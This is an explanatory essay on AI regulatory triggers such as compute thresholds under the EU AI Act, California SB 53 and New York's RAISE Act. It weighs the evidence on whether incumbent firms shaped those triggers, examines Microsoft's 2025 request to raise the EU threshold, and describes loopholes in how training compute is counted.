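# Which AI Regulatory Triggers Resist Being Shaped by Incumbent Firms

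## What is a regulatory trigger, and how can one tell that a firm has shaped it?

A regulatory trigger is the fact or event that makes a legal duty apply to a firm, a product or an incident. Most regulation has one. A private employer in the United States comes under the federal family-leave statute once it has 50 employees, and a company that plans to sell a new medicine first needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration. Since about 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have been writing rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each of those rules needs some way of picking out the models, companies or events that lawmakers have in mind, and lawmakers have tried several:

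- A compute threshold depends on how much arithmetic went into training a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model presumptively poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication.
- A size test depends on revenue, cost or type of product. Under California's SB 53, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
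- A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. A duty might begin, for instance, when testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
- With licensing, the trigger is a plan. A developer would need a government's permission before training or releasing a model.
- With liability, the trigger is harm. Someone whom an AI system has injured sues, and a court decides whether the developer pays.
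- With incident reporting, the trigger is an event. Under SB 53, a developer generally has 15 days to tell California's emergency-services office about a critical safety incident.

The choice of trigger matters to companies at least as much as the duties it imposes, because a firm outside the trigger has no duties, however strict the rest of the text is. Suppose an incumbent (an established firm that already develops or sells leading models) would rather not publish its safety tests. It can oppose the publication duty, or it can try to change the trigger so that the duty doesn't apply to it. The second approach may require changing just one number or definition, in a part of the bill that few people outside the industry read closely.

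Most of the drafting and lobbying records worth comparing come from seven instruments.

| Instrument | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed 2021, in force since August 2024 | Binding EU regulation |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | President Biden's order to US federal agencies |
| California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | State bill that never became law |
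| California SB 53 | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 | State law |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 | State law |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 legislative session | State legislation on frontier AI |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Voluntary commitments by AI companies |

### What counts as capture

Companies took part in the debates over all of these, which is not improper, since their engineers know things about AI models that legislators do not. The worry is regulatory capture, a term that people use loosely. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers a workable definition, under which capture has occurred only if industry influence, through some identifiable mechanism, produced a policy outcome that goes against the public interest.

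Both halves of the definition are necessary. If lawmakers choose a foolish threshold on their own, that is a mistake rather than capture, even when the largest firms profit from it. A company that talks them into a sensible threshold has influenced them but not captured them. Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms through which industry could exert the influence that the second half requires. Some are familiar, such as lobbying, campaign donations and the revolving door of staff between government and industry. Others are less direct, such as funding the academics whom officials consult or flooding an agency with more comments than its staff can assess.

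The first half is harder, since people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. Someone who puts innovation first may consider a high compute threshold good policy, while a colleague considers it capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2014) offer a partial solution. They ask anyone who alleges capture to state a theory of the public interest specific enough that argument could prove it wrong, though they do not choose a theory themselves.

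The theory began with a narrower idea. The economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries demand regulation and political processes supply it. The state can keep competitors out of a market, and firms already in the market will offer votes and money in return. His classic examples were state weight limits for trucks and occupational licences. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the research centre named after Stigler, cites this claim as the main example of how he overclaims. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article.

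Later writers widened the idea. In a 2006 review that Wei and colleagues draw on, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense of capture, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them, from a broad sense that covers special-interest influence over any kind of state intervention. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished capture by its direction. Stigler described firms that wanted more regulation as a barrier to entry, but firms can also make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Their examples include rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which federal bank regulators displaced state mortgage laws. They observe that most of the recent alarm about capture concerns the corrosive kind, and suggest that corrosive capture might be more common because every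 firm in an industry can gain from lighter rules, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others, making it harder to unite behind.

An AI trigger can keep out competitors or spare an incumbent from regulation. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs €2 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 0.02% of revenue for an incumbent with €10 billion in revenue, but 10% for a start-up with €20 million. A trigger that covers both companies works as an entry barrier, and the incumbent might well consider the €2 million worth paying. A lobbyist seeking corrosive capture, which weakens regulation, would ask for a trigger that covers neither company or leaves out the incumbent's main product. Sponsors of AI bills usually say they want a trigger that covers the large company and exempts the small one. The direction of capture therefore depends heavily on the trigger's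 details, and one cannot infer it from whether a company wanted more or less regulation.

Public debate about AI has focused on the risk that incumbents will use regulation to keep competitors out. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried about the opposite, that industry would get rules too weak to matter or no rules at all. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products and so had no market position to defend. The second argument dates from early 2024, and the industry's revenues have since made it outdated. The first holds up better, but it applies only to companies that train the largest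 models. A firm that adapts someone else's model does not have that expense, so a fixed compliance cost could still decide whether it enters the market.

### Why a firm's support proves little

A large AI company's endorsement of a bill is weak evidence that the bill serves the company, but critics often conclude that it must. Historians of regulation have long made the same kind of inference.

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. The Commission, he wrote, "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer predicted. Showing that the Commission went on to favour the railroads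 requires evidence of what it did.

Carpenter and Moss criticize a more recent example in the same way. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He inferred that the cost of compliance was now keeping newcomers out. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss note that inertia would explain the firms' silence equally well, as would broad public support for the limit or the many points at which the American system can block a rule change.

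AI has a close parallel. Several leading developers publish a safety framework, which states the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. A law requiring every developer to publish one costs these companies little. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want rules that codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to meet the same standard. That is a real motive for raising barriers. But a company that adopted the practice because it thought it was right would also want a law requiring it, so one cannot tell the motive from the endorsement letter.

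Other interviewees said a company may also back regulation because it believes public safety should come first, wants predictable rules more than light ones, or enjoys seeing a rival's unpopular conduct restricted. But according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that publicly favour regulation of general-purpose AI are much less favourable in private.

The fact that a firm gains from a trigger does not prove that the firm shaped it either. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so that a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". It is also not enough to show that a company asked for a change and got it. The original text may have contained an error that the company noticed first, universities or small developers may have asked for the same change, or a legislator may have needed it to win the vote of a colleague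 who had never heard of the company.

### Accusing others of capture

Accusing a firm of shaping a rule can also serve the accuser. A company that dislikes a safety bill can argue about the bill's merits, or it can describe the bill as a scheme by its larger competitors. The second approach discredits both the bill and the competitors, and it lets the company present itself as a defender of small business.

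Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of regulatory capture seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include 2023 statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. That year Andreessen Horowitz both warned of other companies' hold on government and announced that it would itself donate to candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One interviewee reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

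The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), who has no product to sell, makes the argument too. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he holds that large technology companies are likely to shape any law that targets a specific technology, and this is one of his reasons for leaving AI mostly to the general law of torts, contracts and crime. He may be right about the companies' influence, but Carpenter and Moss would object to the conclusion he draws from it, since they think capture nearly always comes in degrees. Under what they call weak capture, special interests have made a rule worse than it could have been, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no rule or an entirely new one. Later in the same volume, Moss and Carpenter say they suspect strong capture is far less common. If so, abolition is usually the wrong remedy,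 and it may be what a corrosive lobbyist hopes for.

A self-interested accusation can still be true, of course. It needs the same checking as any other claim a company makes about a bill.

### How good is the evidence on AI?

Fairly little research examines how much AI companies influence AI rules, and most of it measures that influence only indirectly.

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two interviewees had worked in Congress. The others came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, four of them in the EU or the UK. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as an important mechanism, meaning that companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, industry influence on academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding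 of information in nine. Most interviewees nevertheless thought US policy on general-purpose AI did not yet amount to capture.

The interviewees are informed, and interviews are probably the best tool available for studying meetings that leave few public traces. But the counts show how many experts consider a mechanism important, not how often it changes a law. The interviewer also showed everyone a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the answers partly reflect the table. No one then working for a developer of general-purpose models took part, and in early 2024 there was little binding AI law anywhere for companies to have captured.

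The same paper reports that industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held that year were with industry. This imbalance in access justifies suspicion, but the figures do not show what anyone asked for.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from around the time of the three international AI summits of 2023 to 2025 and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection of articles about capture. About half of the 100 articles contained a justifying story, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

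The authors say clearly that their total of 249 does not measure how much capture there is, and they make no claim about causes or regulatory outcomes. Under the two-part definition, they counted possible mechanisms, and the bad outcome still has to be shown. Some of the most common entries do not concern the writing of rules. Disregard for existing copyright, privacy or labour law is serious, but a company can break a law without having helped to draft it. The frequencies also depend on the source, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the hand-collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Mechanisms are hard to identify in the articles. Two annotators read each one, and on the first pass they picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the cases they could not resolve. The taxonomy is useful as a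 list of places to search, but the counts should not carry much weight.

Firms' own words are available in bulk from the European Commission's public consultation of February to June 2020, held about a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It drew 1,216 contributions, 505 of them from identifiable organisations with a base in the EU. The questionnaire asked for answers on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes comparison possible:

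| Respondents | Concern about AI's risks | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |

Businesses wanted less regulation than everyone else, but still wanted a good deal of it. Technology companies did not differ reliably from other businesses in how much regulation they wanted. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

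This evidence covers only the preferences that organisations stated publicly to a regulator, not what they said in private or whether they got what they asked for. The questions behind the second score also covered duties, such as training data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, rather than which companies or models should owe them, so they provide no direct evidence about triggers. The figures do show that businesses on average ask for lighter rules, so a letter asking for them is weak evidence of anything unusual. A request for a particular number or exemption is much more informative.

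*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the arguments in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from individual businesses. One theory of capture predicts that companies will overwhelm agencies with technical material that nobody else can match. If they had done so here, their comments should have contained more citations than the others.

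Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory. That seems right within its limits, but counting citations misses confidential data that a company presents at a private meeting, and the researchers did not trace whether any comment changed a rule. The older work they review on that question conflicts. Early studies of US rulemaking found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, later ones found that it did, and computer analyses of large comment collections have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

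### Comparing requests with outcomes

None of this research follows a particular AI trigger from a company's request to the final text. Because the drafts and many of the letters are public, one can do that by hand for several of the seven instruments, in three steps.

The first step is to find a dated written request: a letter to a legislator, a consultation response, a proposed amendment, or a lobbying paper obtained by journalists. Requests from trade associations count too. Tran and colleagues found that associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and they suggest that companies make the informal case and leave the legal one to their associations. A search limited to companies' own letters would therefore miss the requests most likely to contain draft wording.

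The next step is to compare the text from before the firm's request with the text from after it. The more closely the change matches the request, the stronger the evidence that the firm shaped it. Suppose a draft bill has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer writes in March to ask for 10^26, and the June version has 10^26. This suggests that the developer influenced the bill, but 10^26 is a round number that already appeared in Executive Order 14110, and a drafter could have taken it from there. If the June version also reproduced an odd phrase from the developer's letter, coincidence would be much harder to believe.

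The third step, which takes the most work, is to look for other explanations. Someone else may have asked for the change, a committee report may have given a reason for it, or another government may have just adopted the same language. It also helps to count failed requests, because a company that wins two changes out of twenty has a different kind of influence from one that wins two out of two. Even an official acknowledgement of a comment does not prove that the comment changed the rule. One analysis that Tran and colleagues review covered 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text had not changed in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. The author's explanation is that agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, to build a record that will hold up in court.

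A match that survives all this is consistent with influence but does not prove it. Even proof of influence would not show that the change was bad for the public, which is the other half of the definition. Carpenter and Moss set a similar standard. They require a stated account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. They concede that such a strict standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are now far more common than missed ones.

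For AI, there is some reason to worry about the missed ones too. The method works best on direct advocacy, which leaves documents behind. It works worst on agenda-setting, the mechanism the experts named most often, because a company that has already shaped how officials think about a problem may find its preferences in the first draft, with no earlier version to compare it with. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, in 2023, and some of the experts told Wei and colleagues they feared that such announcements were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. A legislature could later build a law around safety frameworks without anyone having written a letter asking for it. Threats can be equally hard to detect. Carpenter and Moss describe models, including one by Dal Bó and the economist Rafael Di Tella, in which a regulator who would like to serve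 the public backs off for fear of political or legal retaliation.

### Four questions for every trigger

The record will often be inconclusive about what a company did, so it also helps to ask four questions about what each trigger would allow a company to do.

A legislature, an agency, a standards body or, in practice, the companies themselves may write the definition of a trigger. Developers, for example, took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A numerical definition leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase such as "critical safety incident", although someone still has to decide what counts toward the number.

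Triggers differ in who produces the measurement. A developer keeps the records of its own training runs and usually runs the first tests of its own models. A person who sues over an injury has evidence of the injury but may need the company's files to show what caused it. Where only the company can measure, the government depends on the company's candour. Withholding information was among the four mechanisms that Wei and colleagues' interviewees named most often.

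Firms can shape a trigger by changing who is exempt from it. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to weaken the EU AI Act by raising compute thresholds and by broadening the definition of open-source software, which the Act regulates more lightly. For a company whose models fit the broader definition, the two changes have much the same effect, but the exemption attracts less attention than the threshold.

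A firm's chances to shape a trigger after it is adopted depend on who can change it. A trigger written into a statute stays the same until legislators vote again, which protects it from quiet revision but also lets it go out of date. An agency with the power to update a threshold can keep pace with the technology, but companies can keep lobbying that agency for years after the public has lost interest. In the United States, Congress can also displace a state's law (preemption), so a company that lost the argument over a trigger in California or New York can try again in Congress.

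## Can firms shape a compute threshold?

A firm might try to change either the number in a compute threshold or the rules about which arithmetic counts toward it. Requests to change the number are fairly easy to notice. The counting rules get less attention, although they can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered.

### Estimating training compute

Training adjusts a language model's internal values, called parameters, using text split into words or fragments of words, called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula for large models of the usual design.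 The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Take a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but less than half the 10^26 that American lawmakers have preferred. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

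A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with one billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged half that speed, training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

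The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8.0 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin makes no difference for a flagship model several times over the threshold.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in use, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. A company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and what its safety testers had found. The order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and set 10^26 as the threshold until it did.

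No model on the market had reached the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and sees no strong technical basis for the figure. The threshold therefore burdened no firm on the day it took effect, which may help explain why it met little resistance.

The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024. It kept the 10^26 threshold and would have required quarterly reports from companies that had carried out a training run of that size or planned one within six months. The department took public comments for a month but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No binding definition ever existed, so companies' comments cannot have changed one.

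The 10^26 placeholder has remained in use since the order ended. Maldonado notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 all use it, as does a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives. Anyone who influenced the choice in 2023 therefore influenced several later laws without having to lobby for the number again. Comparing drafts cannot detect this kind of agenda-setting. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* records that AI companies were among the early supporters of compute thresholds in general, but this support does not show that they chose the number.

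The EU's threshold came out of a more public fight. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliamentary Research Service, recounts how the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added one. Companies lobbied hard on it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 66% of the meetings members of the Parliament held on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed amendments. The large American companies wanted lawmakers to leave general-purpose models unregulated.

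Some of the newest European firms wanted much the same. Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023, and Germany's Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped Mistral make its case. That November, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that foundation models face only "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

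They did not get that. Under the compromise of December 2023, every general-purpose model carries some documentation and copyright duties, and the heavier duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, apply only to models with systemic risk. The 10^25 threshold, unlike the American one, covered models that already existed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25.

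A two-tier rule suits a start-up with modest models better than one set of heavy duties for everyone, so the campaign by Mistral and the French government may well have affected the rule's structure. Attributing the threshold figure to a company would require a dated request for that figure, and most of the recorded lobbying sought to escape regulation altogether. Mistral was not an incumbent in 2023, which shows that a new entrant with a friendly government can also put pressure on a trigger.

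### Rebutting the presumption

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, which usually means before training starts, because companies book their chips in advance. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk.

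The European Commission has made it fairly hard for a developer to avoid the heavier duties once its model crosses the threshold. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while officials consider the case. It can argue that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it may use actual or forecast test scores as evidence. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it treats safeguards as part of what the duties require. If the Commission agrees that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, the heavier duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

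Under this definition, the rebuttal helps followers more than leaders. An incumbent with the best model in the world has almost no case, while a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model well behind the leaders has a decent one, which improves as the leaders advance. However, the rebuttal also gives companies a private channel to officials. The developer supplies the test results, and officials must respect its business secrets, so outsiders may have little chance to check a borderline decision.

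The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk. But a provider's duty to notify the Commission depends mainly on compute figures, so someone at the Commission or on its scientific panel would have to notice a capable model below the threshold.

### Microsoft's request of June 2025

Microsoft made the clearest written request to change the EU threshold. In a three-page paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the company asked to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, "ideally before model requirements start to apply on 2 August 2025". It argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than the legislation was meant to cover. Microsoft sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 23 June, according to its German lobby-register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*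 (2024), which it has since updated.

Microsoft's paper reached a national ministry while the Commission was still drafting its guidelines and governments could still object. The AI Office's consultation draft, *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the Obligations of Providers* (2025), had said that responses would be important input, but that consultation closed on 22 May. The paper arrived after that date, one week before the 30 June meeting where the Commission showed the member states an early version of the final text.

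The paper contains a good deal besides the number, so one can count wins and losses.

| What Microsoft asked for | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Raise the systemic-risk line to 10^26 FLOP | Left it at 10^25 |
| Offer capability tests as an alternative to compute | Kept compute, and said it would keep looking for other criteria |
| Stop counting compute used to generate synthetic training data | Still counts it, unless the data is publicly accessible or the experiment failed |
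| Stop adding the compute of a base model to that of a later modification | Left this sum out of its section on modifiers, but still counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on |
| Accept robust estimates, with an explanation of the method | Accepts estimates within 30%, with documented assumptions |

The first two requests failed, and the third achieved little. The last two were partly met, but each result can be explained without the firms' influence. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft already allowed approximations. On modifications, Microsoft itself pointed out that the sum could impose the heaviest duties on a small downstream company after a trivial change, and small companies had good reason to raise the same objection themselves.

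The largest numerical change in the guidelines raised the threshold at which a model counts as general-purpose at all from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Microsoft had not requested this change in its paper. The Commission explained in a footnote that several of the models on which it had based the lower figure came from academic and non-profit groups that had trained them purely for research. Reuters, in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), described the guidelines as an attempt to counter companies' complaints about the regulatory burden. Both accounts can be true, but 10^23 is so far below the training compute of a leading model that the change is of little use to an incumbent.

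The request for 10^26 had other backers. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, was among the experts who favoured a revision, and he has no obvious interest in sparing Microsoft. If the Commission had agreed, it would have been hard to tell whose argument had persuaded it.

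The Commission has not yet agreed to change the threshold, which appears to be where it was in 2023. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal document cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments. The European Parliamentary Research Service mentions no new threshold in an overview updated on 21 October 2026.

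The change would have sharply reduced the number of models covered by the presumption in 2025. The 405-billion-parameter model, at 3.8 × 10^25, would have dropped out. The 70-billion-parameter model was already out, and Grok 3 would have stayed in. In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models worldwide were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning, so Microsoft's number would have removed roughly 28 of the 30 from the presumption. Not all of these were on sale in the EU, and the Commission could still have designated individual models, but it would have had to justify each designation.

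If this was capture at all, it would have been corrosive capture, and it would also have benefited companies other than the incumbents. A company about to train a model above 10^26 FLOP gains nothing for that model, while a company behind it whose best model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP avoids the heavier duties entirely.

### What the count leaves out

A developer that cannot change the threshold may still keep its own compute total below it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the legal term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of their examples, Chrysler designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. They found little documented avoision of the AI Act so far, and what follows therefore describes opportunities more than established practice.

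**Distillation** trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The European Commission does not count the compute that trained the parent. It does count the compute used to generate training text, including text the developer discards, unless the developer makes the text public. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model writes part of the private training text for the 70-billion-parameter one. Generating each token takes about 2 × 405 billion operations, so a trillion tokens add 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the smaller model's total to 7.1 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold of 10^25. The total reaches the threshold only if the parent writes about 4.6 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

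Microsoft's request on synthetic data would have removed even that limit. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation and related ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, and recommend that regulators adjust for the reduction. New York's RAISE Act at first explicitly covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that legislators removed this provision in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording.

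This gap favours incumbents somewhat, because they already own large parent models, while a newcomer must find one whose owner allows distillation. But the advantage is limited in the EU, where an incumbent's parent model probably already exceeds the threshold. Distillation spares the company a second set of duties for the smaller model, but the company must still meet its duties for the parent.

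The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold itself. Fine-tuning, meaning extra training for a particular purpose, usually takes around 1% of the original compute. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest case known to Heim and Koessler (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024) took about 14%. The Commission concedes that few modifications meet its test today and calls the test forward-looking.

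Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower threshold, with US authorities starting to count fine-tuning when it reaches 15% of the original compute. They found that fine-tuning raises a model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. Executive Order 14110 had left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, but California's SB 53 includes it.

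Under the EU test, a company that does not know how much compute went into the original model, and cannot estimate it, gets a substitute limit. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, well below the limit for a company that knows it is modifying the 405-billion-parameter model. Original developers do not have to tell their customers the compute figure, so their choice whether to disclose it can determine how much compute a customer may use to modify a model before taking on duties of its own.

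**Compute used for answers.** Reasoning models use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer, and neither the EU nor the American thresholds count it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer that uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can often reach the same abilities with about a hundredth of the training compute. At that ratio, a model as capable as the 405-billion-parameter one might need only 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The developer pays for the extra compute on every question, so this is an expensive way to avoid regulation for a product with millions of users. It might be affordable for a small group with a few hard and dangerous problems.

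A developer might try to stay under a compute threshold by training a model in two stages, each below the threshold, and calling the results separate models. This doesn't work in the EU, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model. When someone merges several models, the Commission adds up the compute used for all of them. Orrick notes that under the earlier draft, a developer's own modifications could create a new model.

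Splitting the work between independent companies is a better way to stay under the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and another, not acting on its behalf, adds 2.9 × 10^24. The final model has used 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company stayed under the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Under the Commission's usual tests, neither has to notify anyone. This loophole is small because the second company must stay below that one-third limit. Microsoft objected to counting the base and modification compute together, which would have covered this case.

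Heim and Koessler, by contrast, argue that compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model, which poses less risk. They would count only the main training run, arguing that fine-tuning uses little compute, is hard to track and is absent from the research linking compute to performance. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Their argument dates from 2024, when reasoning models had barely reached the market. A threshold that counts only the main run now looks too easy to stay under, and the EU's broader definition seems better, though it leaves companies more to dispute.

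### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, because the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold annually. At that pace, if the threshold were raised tenfold, frontier models would pass it again in about a year and a half.

In December 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models were above 10^25 FLOP and none was known to be above 10^26. By the following April the counts were about 30 and two. Kumar and Manning projected the totals forward by estimating how much computing power the world would devote to AI, what share would go into training, and how developers would divide it between large and small models:

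| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast could be too high for the EU, because some of these models will never be sold there. It could also be too low, because it uses a database of notable models and ignores modified versions. The research group Epoch AI, as cited by Maldonado, projects lower numbers for the higher threshold, with roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

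If the median projections are about right, raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 would put about half of the models above 10^25 below the threshold. In April 2025, the same change would have done so for 28 out of 30 models. An incumbent would therefore have less to gain from the change at the end of 2028 than it had when Microsoft asked for it.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. They expect this to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and the 405-billion-parameter model would fall below it.

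A relative threshold stays current without lobbying, which is an advantage over a fixed one, but it lets the leading developer change the threshold for everyone. A company that trains a model with ten times the compute of any before it raises the threshold tenfold, which exempts its own older models and those of its competitors, though never the new model itself. The regulator must also know the size of the largest training run, and a leader that kept this figure secret would keep the threshold lower for its rivals.

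### Does compute track the risk?

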